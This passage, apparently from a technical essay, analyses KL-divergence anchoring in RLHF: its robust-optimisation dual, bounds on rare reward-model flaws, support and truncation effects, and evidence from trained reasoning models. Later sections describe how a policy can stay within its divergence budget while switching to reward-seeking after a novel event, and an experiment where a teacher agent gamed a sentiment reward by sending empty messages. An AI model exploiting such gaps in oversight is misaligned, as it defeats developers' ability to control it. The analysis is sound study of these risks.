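To check it, raise Δr(y) slightly for one answer. The first term grows at the rate π(y) and the second at the rate π_ref(y) · exp(Δr(y)/β). The two rates are equal at

Δr(y) = β · ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

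At that point E_ref[exp(Δr/β)] is the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is 1, so the second term is zero. The first term is β · KL(π‖π_ref), as required.

Substituting this for the penalty turns KL anchoring into a game:

max over π of min over Δr of { E_π[r − Δr] + β · (E_ref[exp(Δr/β)] − 1) }.

One player chooses the policy to get high reward after the adversary's changes. The adversary lowers the rewards of the answers the policy favours, but incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of each reduction.

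The charge is zero at the adversary's best choice. Brekelmans and colleagues use this fact, in their Proposition 1, to replace the charge with a limit. The adversary may make any change that satisfies

E_ref[exp(Δr/β)] ≤ 1.

This is the feasible set, and it leads to a guarantee. If the true utility is u = r − Δr for some Δr in the set, then

E_π[u] ≥ E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

Training maximises the right-hand side, so a developer can estimate it from the training logs. The inequality holds for any policy, including one that is still far from π\* after training.

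In the example with two outcomes, the logged objective is 1.39. The adversary's best move is to lower the behaviour's reward of 10 by 8.61 and raise the reward for everything else by 1.39. Every answer is then worth 1.39, so every policy does equally well. Ortega and Lee recognised this indifference as characteristic of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

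Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent on a small grid that earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square beside the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping onto the pill and raises the reward for stepping towards the water. Stronger regularisation protects the agent against larger changes but guarantees a lower value. The example uses a known reward, so it is not evidence about the errors that reward models actually make.

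### What the guarantee leaves out

Since exp(x) is at least 1 + x, the condition defining the feasible set implies that E_ref[Δr] is at most zero. The proxy therefore cannot overrate the reference policy's answers on average. If it overrates some of them, it must underrate others.

The guarantee also does not show that training was worthwhile. Suppose the behaviour that scores 10 is really worth −4, while everything else scores zero and is really worth 8.38. These errors lie just inside the feasible set. The anchored policy earns 4.91 on average, which is above the guaranteed 1.39, but the untrained reference policy would have earned 7.76. The guarantee compares the anchored policy's average with a number in the logs, but a developer deciding whether to train at all needs to compare it with what the reference policy would earn.

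### How large an error in one behaviour?

A developer will often worry about a single flaw, such as a style of false proof that the reward model scores too highly. Let p be the total reference probability of all the answers that show the flaw, and δ the amount by which the proxy overrates them. These answers contribute p · exp(δ/β) to the average in the feasible set. No other answer can make a negative contribution, so this amount may not exceed 1, and therefore

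δ ≤ β · ln(1/p).

With β = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁹, the ceiling is 0.1 · 20.7, or about 2.07. With p = 0.05 it is 0.30. The ceiling is higher for rarer behaviour because making that behaviour common requires more nats of divergence from the reference model.

Under Proposition 1, the guarantee covers an overestimate of one answer, even one below the ceiling, only if the proxy underrates other answers. If the proxy is right about all other answers, they contribute 1 − p to the average. The total is then 1 + p · (exp(δ/β) − 1), which exceeds 1 for every positive δ, so the feasible set contains no isolated overestimate, however small. An error can approach the ceiling only if the proxy underrates all the other answers by a large amount.

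A small repair rescues the idea. Take any Δr, inside the set or not, and let

c = β · ln E_ref[exp(Δr/β)].

Subtracting c from every Δr(y) brings the average to exactly 1, so the guarantee applies to the shifted errors. Shifting back costs c:

E_π[u] ≥ E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) − c.

For an isolated overestimate, c = β · ln[1 + p · (exp(δ/β) − 1)]. The table shows c at β = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁹.

| Overestimate δ | Reduction in the guaranteed value, c |
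|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000002 |
| 2.07 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 2.93 |

An isolated error below the ceiling barely lowers the guaranteed value. An error at the ceiling lowers it by about β · ln 2, and beyond that each extra unit of error lowers it by nearly a full unit. The ceiling, β · ln(1/p), is therefore a sound rule of thumb for a rare flaw, although the flaw lies outside the feasible set.

The rule also has a direct interpretation. If the flawed answers would otherwise score the same as the rest, an overestimate of β · ln(1/p) multiplies their weight by 1/p, and they make up about half of what the anchored policy writes. A somewhat smaller overestimate leaves them rare. (If p is zero, no finite overestimate can make them appear at all.)

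Several flaws together lower the ceiling. A thousand separate flaws, each with reference probability 10⁻⁹ and the same overestimate, act like one flaw with probability 10⁻⁶, and the ceiling drops from 2.07 to 1.38. Heavy-tailed errors can make E_ref[exp(Δr/β)] infinite, which leaves no guarantee. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) accordingly proves its performance bounds only for light-tailed noise.

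The extreme example fails the test because the proxy gives +10 to a behaviour worth −10, and this error of 20 exceeds the ceiling of 14.98 at β = 5 and p = 0.05. With c at 6.51, the guaranteed value falls from 1.39 to −5.13. The actual result of −2.80 is above that bound but far worse than the untrained policy's −0.5.

Some developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for randomness. This yields the same policy as an anchor to a uniform reference, but the two objectives differ by a constant. Brekelmans and colleagues show that, under the same duality, the entropy version seems to protect only against rewards that turn out higher than expected. They trace some puzzling conclusions in earlier work to this difference, including a suggestion that stronger regularisation might make a policy less robust.

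### A price or a budget for the policy

A fixed β is the counterpart of multiplier preferences, since training may move the policy any distance at a set price per nat. The counterpart of constraint preferences is a budget:

maximise E_π[r] over all π with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ η.

As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, the penalty is the Lagrangian form of such a limit, so a suitable β gives the same policy as a given budget.

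Ziegler and colleagues, who brought the KL penalty to GPT-2, used a budget in practice. They set a target KL and let a controller adjust β. At each update, the controller computes the gap between the actual and target KL as a fraction of the target, caps it at 0.2 in either direction, and changes β by a tenth of that fraction of its current value. If the policy's KL stays at twice the target, β rises by 2% per update and doubles in about 35 updates. According to Lambert, this brought runs with different random seeds to the same KL, which made them comparable. Developers who still use the KL term have since gone back to a small fixed β.

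The choice between a fixed β and a fixed budget matters when the scale of the rewards changes, as it did for the economist. The probabilities are the same as in her case. At β = 5, the 5% behaviour rises to 0.06 if it scores 1 and to 0.74 if it scores 20, whereas a budget of 0.283 nats gives 0.28 in both cases. But while high stakes make an economist with a fixed θ more cautious, high scores move a policy with a fixed β further from the reference. That is worrying if an extreme score is more likely than an ordinary one to be a mistake.

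A budget usually does not limit how far the policy moves on any single prompt, because developers usually measure KL as an average over many prompts and use one β for all of them. Suppose one behaviour scores 1 on half the prompts and another scores 20 on the other half, each with reference probability 0.05. At β = 5 the average divergence is 0.83 nats, and almost all of it comes from the prompts where the behaviour scores 20.

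### Where the match stops

The economist chooses a plan, and the adversary chooses the model she tests it against. Her KL term affects only the test. KL anchoring involves choosing only one distribution, and users receive its output. Brekelmans and colleagues add an adversary back, but its best move is β · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which anyone can calculate from the two policies without the reward model. *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization* (2026) makes this point for a wider class of penalties, where the adversary "introduces no exogenous structure" and only reflects a penalty the decision maker already faces.

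This weakens the analogy where it matters most. The economist's reference model describes what she is unsure about, and the models near it are those that are hard to distinguish from it using data. A reference policy describes behaviour, whereas the developer is unsure about rewards. The feasible set weights each reward error by how often the reference policy shows the relevant behaviour, not by how likely the reward model is to make that error. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* therefore treats the penalty as a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage a bad proxy can do without correcting the proxy.

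A developer who wants the kind of adversary economists use has to add one, with its own KL term. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, combined a KL term for the agent's choices with another for doubt about its model of the world, and obtained robust planning as a limiting case. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, took a similar approach to reward models. They replace an answer's single score with a distribution of possible scores, such as those from several reward models, and let an adversary tilt that distribution subject to a penalty. They set the penalty's coefficient equal to β for simplicity, but stress that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal.

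Suppose ten reward models score the 5% behaviour, eight at +10 and two at −10. The average score is 6, and anchored training at β = 5 raises the behaviour's probability to 0.15. If an adversary can first reweight the ten models at θ = 5, the score becomes −5 · ln(0.8 · exp(−2) + 0.2 · exp(2)), or −2.31, and the same training lowers the probability to 0.03.

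## Checking the support: what happens where the reference gives little or no probability

If the reference gives an outcome zero probability, exponential tilting keeps it at zero, whether an adversary or a training algorithm does the tilting. This tends to hurt the economist, who wants the adversary to find bad outcomes, but help the AI developer, who wants the policy to avoid them.

### What the adversary cannot propose

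Suppose a plan loses 10 if the ball drawn from the urn is green and nothing otherwise. None of the 61 models on the list contains a green ball, so the plan is worth zero at every θ, as if the loss did not exist.

In the 2021 version of their paper, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues assume that if two plans differ only on events to which every structured model gives probability zero, the decision maker's considered judgement ranks them as equal. They call this axiom objective coherence. Her choices follow her judgement, so she also treats the plans as equal when she chooses. Similarly, any unstructured model with a finite penalty must give probability zero to whatever all the structured models exclude, so the protective belt does not cover those events.

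A reasonable defence of the axiom is that if she takes green balls seriously, she should have a structured model that contains one, and a single such model is enough. If she adds a model in which one of the 90 balls is green, the plan's value at θ = 5 drops from zero to −5 · ln[1 + (exp(2) − 1)/90], or −0.34, which is three times the expected loss under the new model. But she must think of green balls before she can add the model, and the fear of misspecification was supposed to cover errors that nobody could write down in advance.

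### Drift, volatility and the infinite future

In continuous time, the same condition prevents the adversary of Hansen and colleagues from changing the volatility of a diffusion, because the penalty would be infinite. Such a change is much less exotic than a green ball.

To see why, cut a year into n equal steps. Under the reference model the shock in each step is normal with mean zero and variance 1/n. Giving it a mean of h/n costs h²/(2n) nats per step, which adds up to h²/2 a year however finely one cuts the year. Raising the volatility by 10% costs

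½ · (1.21 − 1 − ln 1.21) = 0.0097 nats

per step, whatever the length of the step. The yearly bill is 0.12 nats with monthly steps, 2.4 with 250 trading days, and about 945 with a step for every minute of those days. In the limit it is infinite. Someone who watches a diffusion continuously can work out its volatility from any stretch of it, however short, by adding up the squared changes. A model with a different volatility therefore gives probability one to a record that the reference model calls impossible. (With a monthly model, an economist can fear a misjudged volatility quite cheaply. The exclusion comes from continuous time.)

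Requiring absolute continuity over an infinite horizon would exclude too many models. Any two models that satisfied it would imply the same long-run averages, their forecasts would eventually merge, and the decision maker's doubts would fade as data came in. Hansen and colleagues therefore require absolute continuity only over finite intervals. Suppose an adversary gives the shock a mean of 0.3 a year instead of zero. This adds 0.045 nats of relative entropy a year, which comes to 0.45 nats after ten years and grows without limit. Under the distorted model the average shock converges to 0.3, an event that has probability zero under the reference. Discounted at 5% a year, however, the total entropy is 0.045/0.05, or 0.9 nats, and the adversary may use the model.

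So the adversary can assign positive probability to some events to which the reference gives zero probability, but only events that no finite record could confirm. The published version of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' paper allows the same discounted measure.

### Models that disagree about what is possible

Epstein and Ji (2013), in *Ambiguous Volatility and Asset Pricing in Continuous Time*, argue that there is no economic reason to require all the models to agree about which events are impossible. In their view, economists adopt this rule because the usual mathematics needs a single probability measure to define the impossible events.

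Their own example also uses urns. Each period, a ball is drawn from a new urn, and a price rises if the ball is red, falls if it is green and stays the same if it is yellow. Each urn holds 100 balls, with equal numbers of red and green, but the investor knows only that at most 20 are yellow. The variance per period can therefore be anywhere from 0.8 to 1, and it may differ between urns. In the continuous-time limit, a model with variance 0.8 throughout and a model with variance 1 throughout put all their probability on different price paths.

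Epstein and Ji argue that a competent investor can remain uncertain about future volatility even though such models are easy to tell apart. She would soon know the past volatility, but if poorly understood factors change from one period to the next, the next period's volatility is as uncertain as ever.

A straddle pays the distance between a share's price and a fixed level, here today's price, so its holder is betting that the price will move. The holder's worst case is the low variance, under which the straddle pays 0.71 on average, while the seller's worst case is the high variance, under which it pays 0.80. A KL adversary that starts from either volatility cannot switch to the other, though it can still distort the drift.

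One compromise is to let volatility vary at random and allow the adversary to distort volatility's drift, so that the KL framework still applies. The investor must then be fully confident about the volatility of volatility, and Epstein and Ji doubt that she usually has better evidence about that than about volatility itself.

Their own approach has drawbacks as well. The companion paper, Epstein and Ji's *Ambiguous Volatility, Possibility and Utility in Continuous Time* (2011), shows that no single measure can define the impossible events for their set of models. (If the set were finite or countable, a mixture of the models could do so, because it would give positive probability to any event that at least one of them does.) Updating is also awkward, because an event may occur that some of the models ruled out. Epstein and Ji handle this by specifying a drift and a volatility under each hypothesis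 for every date and every history, including histories that are impossible under that hypothesis. The investor must also choose the bounds on volatility, and the model assumes that prices never jump. The approach excludes fewer events, but it still excludes some.

### Events that nobody has thought of

In Epstein and Ji's model, the investor knows what might vary, but other theorists ask what a person should do after an event she gave no probability or had never imagined.

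Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, give the decision maker a ranked list of fallback beliefs. When something happens that her current beliefs ruled out, she applies Bayes' rule to the first belief on the list that allowed it. This always yields an answer, but someone has to draw up the list beforehand.

Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism" for events a decision-maker had never conceived of. When she discovers a new possibility, she assigns it a probability without changing the relative likelihoods of the old ones. If she thought rain was twice as likely as snow, she still does after learning about hail. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) extends Bayes' rule to evidence that involves something she was unaware of, and restricts the probability of the new events only as far as Bayesianism requires. Neither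 rule determines how likely she should think hail is.

These are rules for afterwards. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, considers beliefs held beforehand. A funding agency cannot give a probability to an invention it has not imagined, but it can give one to "the next project produces something new". In one family of rules, after n projects of which k produced something new, that probability is

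(a · k + b) / (n + b),

where b reflects the initial expectation of novelty and a reflects how far past novelties raise the expectation of more. After 20 projects and 5 novelties, a = 0.5 and b = 1 give 0.17. With a = 0 and b = 1, a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, the answer is 0.05 however many novelties there have been. Schipper works out which choices among bets would reveal such beliefs, and shows that these rules satisfy reverse Bayesianism.

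An economist could borrow the idea and add "something unforeseen" to the reference model. If she gives it a probability of 0.05 and a supposed loss of 10, an adversary at θ = 5 would raise that probability to 0.28, as in the earlier example. The hard part is choosing the loss, because she must put a utility on something she cannot describe. A guess seems better than an implicit loss of zero, but the robust plan depends on it.

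### A zero in the reference policy

The reference policy may give some behaviour a probability of exactly zero, for example because the software blocks it. Any policy that gives that behaviour positive probability is then infinitely far from the reference, so no finite reward can make up for the penalty.

The opposite of the claim under test is therefore true in this case. When the reference gives something zero probability, an economist is unprepared for it, but a developer's anchor prevents the AI from doing it, so errors in the reward for that behaviour do no harm.

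The protection covers only what the policy does. A zero probability under the reference policy gives no information about what users or the world will do, or about whether the reference policy behaves well in a new situation. The anchor also does little to preserve good behaviour, because KL(policy‖reference policy) stays finite when the policy stops doing something the reference policy does. If the reference policy adds a safety warning to half of its answers about medicines, a policy that never adds one can be only ln 2 (about 0.69) nats away.

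Exact zeros are rare in language models. A model computes a score for every possible token, then exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?*, finite scores mean that every token has a positive probability, and so does every finite string that the generation rules permit. Zeros appear when software blocks certain tokens or samples only from the most likely ones, such as those that together make up 95% of the probability. A developer who uses such a cut-off should check whether the KL term uses the full distribution or the truncated one. If it uses the full distribution, the anchor imposes only a finite penalty on tokens that the reference policy never produces in use.

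### How much rare behaviour a budget allows

Since almost nothing has probability zero, what matters in practice is the price of behaviour that is merely rare. Let p be the reference probability of some behaviour, counting every answer that shows it, and let s be its probability under the trained policy. Then

KL(policy‖reference policy) ≥ s · ln(s/p) + (1 − s) · ln[(1 − s)/(1 − p)].

The right-hand side is the divergence when we sort all answers into two groups, those that show the behaviour and those that don't. Sorting discards detail, which can never increase a KL divergence. The two sides are equal if training shifts probability between the groups without changing the relative probabilities within each group, so this way of reaching s has the smallest divergence. Setting the right-hand side equal to the budget and solving for s gives the highest probability of the behaviour that the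 budget allows, whatever the reward.

| Reference probability p | Budget of 0.1 nats | Budget of 1 nat | Budget of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| one in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| one in a billion | 0.68% | 5.9% | 52% |

If training can diverge from the reference by 1 nat, it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to at most 9.5%, making it about 95,000 times as common. For a one-in-a-billion behaviour, the maximum is still 5.9%, because the divergence required depends on the logarithm of p, the behaviour's probability under the reference. Making the behaviour certain requires ln(1/p) nats, which is 13.8 for one in a million and 20.7 for one in a billion. The table shows the worst case, which training reaches only if the reward is large enough to justify the divergence.

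Averaging over prompts makes the problem worse, because an average divergence of 0.1 nats can consist of 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest. On the prompts with 10 nats, behaviour that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference can reach a probability of 76%.

The anchor is much better at keeping out a particular text than a type of behaviour. If the reference gives each token of a 500-token answer a probability of about 0.37 (1 nat per token), making that exact answer certain requires a KL divergence of 500 nats from the reference. Making a behaviour certain requires less divergence because many texts show the same behaviour. It requires even less if the reference would continue the behaviour once it had begun, since the policy then has to diverge only in the opening words.

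Developers also seldom know p, the probability that the reference gives to a behaviour. Wu and colleagues give the standard bound. If the behaviour never appears in n independent samples, p is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. For 8,192 samples, that bound is 0.00037. If p were that high, a budget of 1 nat would let the policy raise the behaviour's probability to about 19%. Showing with the same confidence that p is below one in a million takes about three million samples with no cases, and the result holds only for the prompt, or fixed mix of prompts, that was sampled.

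### What training does to rare solutions

Wu and colleagues tested whether support affects reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. They compared models before and after this training by giving both versions the same questions many times. They counted a question as within a model's practical support if at least one of the model's answers passed the check. For models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers per mathematics question, and up to 16,384 on some puzzle tasks. For a few other comparisons, they sampled 256.

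| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

In all eight comparisons, the models lost more questions than they gained, but they became far more reliable on the questions they kept. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first ProRL model solved 96% at the first attempt, up from 12% before training, though both versions solved all of them with 2,048 attempts. On a harder set, the original model solved none at the first attempt and 90% with 4,096 attempts, while the trained model solved 88% at the first attempt. Training made very rare solutions common, which does not require any change in the exact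 support.

The losses from training show up only when the model gets many attempts. On a leg-counting task, training raised the success rate on the first attempt from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the original model reached 40% and the trained model only 30%.

The evidence suggests that the anchor does not cause this leash. Wu and colleagues prove that, when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the exact anchored solution multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1. Ideal anchoring would therefore make no correct answer less likely. The losses must come from how actual training departs from the ideal, for example by learning from a limited number of samples or by letting a change on one question affect the answers to another.

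Losses also occur with DAPO, a training method designed to work without a KL penalty. In one DAPO run, a small model gained 13 problems and lost 22 on an olympiad set after 30 steps, and gained 5 and lost 61 after 300. Ordinary supervised training from the same model and data set did better on coverage, gaining 28 questions and losing 18 on a benchmark called Minerva, where DAPO gained 12 and lost 34. This is probably because reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the policy writes, whereas supervised training supplies answers from outside. However, Wu and colleagues compared complete training recipes, and they say that separating the causes would take matched experiments.

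The counts are also somewhat noisy. A question that a model solves once in 8,000 attempts may drop out of the count by chance, and a checker that occasionally accepts a wrong answer has more chances to do so over thousands of attempts. Even so, chance alone does not easily explain 175 losses against 48 gains. But these models are small, and the results give little evidence of how far a much larger model can improve with longer training.

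### Does the anchor keep out good behaviour too?

If the reference gives an answer exactly zero probability, the formula forbids it, whether the answer is excellent or harmful. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that losing good answers is also a practical problem. Training often restrains the policy in two ways. The KL term keeps it near the initial model, and a second mechanism keeps each update close to the current policy. As the current policy moves away from the initial model, the region close to both shrinks and may exclude answers that score well but have little reference support.

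Their remedy divides the KL penalty between the two models, with a share α for the initial policy and 1 − α for the current one. This is equivalent to a single anchor at a blend of the two,

π_initial^α · π_current^(1−α), rescaled to sum to one,

which moves as training proceeds. Judged by GPT-4-Turbo, answers from their method beat those of the initial model 92.4% of the time on average over three tasks, against 85.2% for the best rival. Most of the advantage came from summarisation (98.3% against 83.0%), and on harmlessness there was almost none (85.8% against 85.5%).

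He and colleagues describe this as exploring beyond the reference's support, which is true only in the practical sense. For any α above zero, the blend is still zero wherever the initial policy is zero. The moving anchor is also less different from a fixed one than it looks. If the rewards stay fixed and training continues until the policy stops changing, the policy π satisfies

π ∝ π_initial^α · π^(1−α) · exp(r/β), and therefore π ∝ π_initial · exp(r/(αβ)).

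That is the ordinary anchored solution with a penalty weight of αβ instead of β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, values that appear in the paper's experiments, the weight is eventually 0.005. The method approaches a much weaker anchor in small steps. This may well be a better way to train, but it does not show that a fixed anchor of the same eventual strength would exclude the good answers. The paper does vary β for the rival methods, and its own method still performs better at comparable divergence. However, it measures its own method's divergence partly from the current policy, which makes that divergence look smaller.

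Weakening the anchor lets in bad new behaviour as easily as good. By the rule of thumb for rare flaws, behaviour with probability p under the reference makes up about half of what the policy writes when its reward advantage is β · ln(1/p). For one-in-a-million behaviour, that advantage is 0.69 when β is 0.05 and 0.07 when β is 0.005, whether it reflects real merit or a mistake in the reward model. When He and colleagues set α to zero, which removed the initial policy from the anchor, the answers grew needlessly long and 8% of them lacked the marker that ends an answer.

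## Checking novel situations: when the reference policy is only an estimate of a trusted one

A zero probability in the reference policy protects the developer only if it falls on an act the developer wants to rule out. Ideally, a developer would anchor an AI to someone trustworthy, such as an expert who never fabricates a result. In practice, the anchor is a model that learned to predict what such people write. The model gives some probability to acts the expert would never take. That probability is usually small, but it may not be in situations the training data did not cover.

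Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) concluded in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that, for an idealised learner, very little of the trusted person's restraint remains after this substitution.

### Two small divergences that do not add up

A policy can be close in KL divergence to an imitator, and the imitator close to a trusted person, while the policy's divergence from that person is infinite. Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose the trusted person never produces heads, while the imitator produces heads with probability 0.05. KL(trusted‖imitator) is ln(1/0.95), or 0.05 nats, so the imitator is very close to the trusted person by this measure. A trained policy that copies the imitator exactly is zero nats from it, but KL(policy‖trusted) is infinite because the policy sometimes produces heads. If KL(policy‖imitator) is allowed to reach 0.1 nats, the policy can raise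 the probability of heads to 17%.

The gap is easy to locate:

KL(policy‖trusted) = KL(policy‖imitator) + E_policy[ln(imitator/trusted)].

The anchor limits the first term on the right, but nothing limits the second, which measures how much the imitator overstates the trusted person's probabilities, averaged over what the policy does. Training the imitator makes KL(trusted‖imitator) small, but this divergence is averaged over what the trusted person does. Behaviour that the person never shows barely affects it, and a policy optimised for reward may choose exactly that behaviour.

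### What an open-minded imitator cannot rule out

A Bayesian imitator starts with many candidate models of a person and a prior weight for each. It updates the weights as it observes the person, and predicts with the weighted average of the models. Suppose it has two models of a driver, one in which the driver is always careful and another, with a prior weight of 0.001, in which the driver is careful until the first snowfall and speeds every day after that. A million days without snow would leave the weights unchanged, because both models predict the same careful driving on those days.

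Then it snows. The imitator assigns a probability of 0.001 to "speeds from now on", so a policy can speed for good with a total penalty of ln(1000), or 6.9 nats. The whole penalty falls on the first day. After that day of speeding, the imitator assigns probability 1 to the second kind of driver, so further speeding adds no penalty.

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues generalises this example to Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. Its candidate models are all the computable models, and a model whose program is n bits long has a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. In the proof, K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its argument, U is the imperfect utility function that training maximises, E is an event that has just happened for the first time, and v is any target below the best attainable value of U. The proof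 goes as follows.

1. Take any model of the trusted person. Build a variant that makes the same predictions until E occurs and afterwards predicts a policy that achieves more than v.
2. The variant's program is longer by at most Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d bits. Here ξ is the probability that the learner gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for the policy and switches to it.
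3. The variant's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Until E occurs the two predict identically, so no amount of data changes that ratio.
4. Every model has such a variant, so when E occurs the imitator gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight to the reward-seeking policy.

Following that policy from then on adds at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, to the divergence from the reference policy. (The 2024 version of the paper divides by ln 2 where the proof requires multiplying, so its bound is true but looser.) The Δ-bit limit does not depend on how long the policy continues or how safely the trusted person behaved.

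The awkward term is K(v · ξ), which appears because the search needs a stopping condition. Since v is free, it can be chosen to make the product simple, perhaps by accepting a slightly lower target. Nobody knows Δ for a real system. If it were 300 bits, the search would require 208 nats, while a run of 100,000 tokens at an average of 0.01 nats per token uses 1,000 nats.

More data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and it does so very slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, because very large numbers can have very short descriptions. For example, "step number ten to the power of a billion" takes one line to specify, and that step will be unprecedented when it arrives. A policy can also imitate the reference until a suitable event occurs, which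 uses none of its budget and leaves all of it available afterwards.

This undermines the claim under test. Solomonoff's learner gives positive probability to every computable behaviour, so the bad policy is inside the reference's support, yet the anchor still fails to stop it. The support that matters is the trusted person's, which the developer does not have.

The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy can stay within the allowed divergence from the reference policy, but it doesn't show that training will find such a policy. The result is alarming only if near-maximal scores are bad, for instance because the surest way to get them is to seize control of the reward. Cohen and colleagues assume this based on earlier arguments, and they also assume that the agent is clever enough to see such strategies.

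Cohen and colleagues do not reject KL as the measure, because total variation distance does worse. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, so a limit of 0.05 lets a policy take an action with 5% probability even if the reference never takes it. They prove that under such a limit the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the imperfect utility, even when the reference is the trusted person.

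### A teacher that stops talking

To see whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model used without further training, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's reference policy. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

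A fixed penalty per token did not work for them, because either the reward from a strategy outweighed it or the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a network that cannot exceed a given total divergence per episode, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents learned to send empty messages, because the student tends to reply to an empty message with another, and the classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Empty turns use hardly any tokens, so many of these rewards fit into one episode. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used most of it on the first few replies, after which both sides stayed silent. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it could not force this pattern but still used nearly its whole budget trying, with moderate success.

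GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the more heavily optimised teacher won.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the reference | 11.3% (± 3.6) | 4.0% (± 2.2) |
| 10 nats against the reference | 15.3% (± 4.1) | 29.0% (± 5.1) |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% (± 4.3) | 14.3% (± 4.0) |

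With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues have not measured how often a teacher in a real conversation repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you," but they doubt it happens even once in 22,000. If they are right, the agent is further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model of those people, as in the coin example.

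The experiment supports part of the theory. It shows that a model can give a simple, unhuman pattern enough probability for training to exploit, and that once the pattern has started, the model gives a high probability to continuing it. It does not show that high-reward policies are simple in general, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, and it does not test whether novelty makes the problem worse. The model may also favor continued silence simply because language models readily continue any repetition in their context. The failure was mild, and the evidence comes from only six agents, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh that had not learned to score well. Mixtral is also far weaker than the models of late 2026, and today's reference policies are seldom pure imitators.

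### Total divergence and divergence per token

Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token but did not make the teacher behave more normally. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20.

| Total budget | Episode length | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
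| 10 nats | 256 tokens | 0.039 nats |
| 20 nats | 256 tokens | 0.078 nats |
| 20 nats | 512 tokens | 0.039 nats |

The first and last rows have the same average divergence per token, but the agent in the last row was silent far more often. Its total divergence was large enough to cover the switch, which adds divergence only once, and it then had twice as long to benefit. A low average per token is therefore weak evidence that a policy behaves like its reference. Developers should look at the total over a whole answer or task. For an agent that writes 50,000 tokens at 0.039 nats each, that total is 1,950 nats.

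### Wording and plans

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* asked whether staying near a familiar policy explains why language models seldom reach a goal in some bizarre and destructive way, as game-playing systems of the 2010s often did. One commenter was sceptical, arguing that the KL term works mostly sentence by sentence, preventing gibberish but doing little to restrain long-term plans. On this view, a model can still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to cheating.

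The formula applies equally to wording and plans. A one-in-a-million plan can incur a penalty of as little as 13.8 nats, like any other behaviour that rare, whereas a new style adds to the penalty at nearly every token. At 0.1 nats per token, a thousand tokens in an altered style add up to 100 nats. A limit of 20 nats would therefore allow the plan but not the style. The commenter is right about the usual effect, except where the plan is so unnatural for the reference policy that each further step also adds a large penalty.

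*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) provides evidence that a few tokens can redirect a whole answer. The team compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The two versions had almost identical next-token probabilities at more than 98% of positions in a model called SimpleRL, and at over 83% in a model trained with DAPO, which has no KL term.

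They then let one version write and had the other choose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students.

| Who writes | Who chooses at some positions | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Original model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
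| Original model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Original model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

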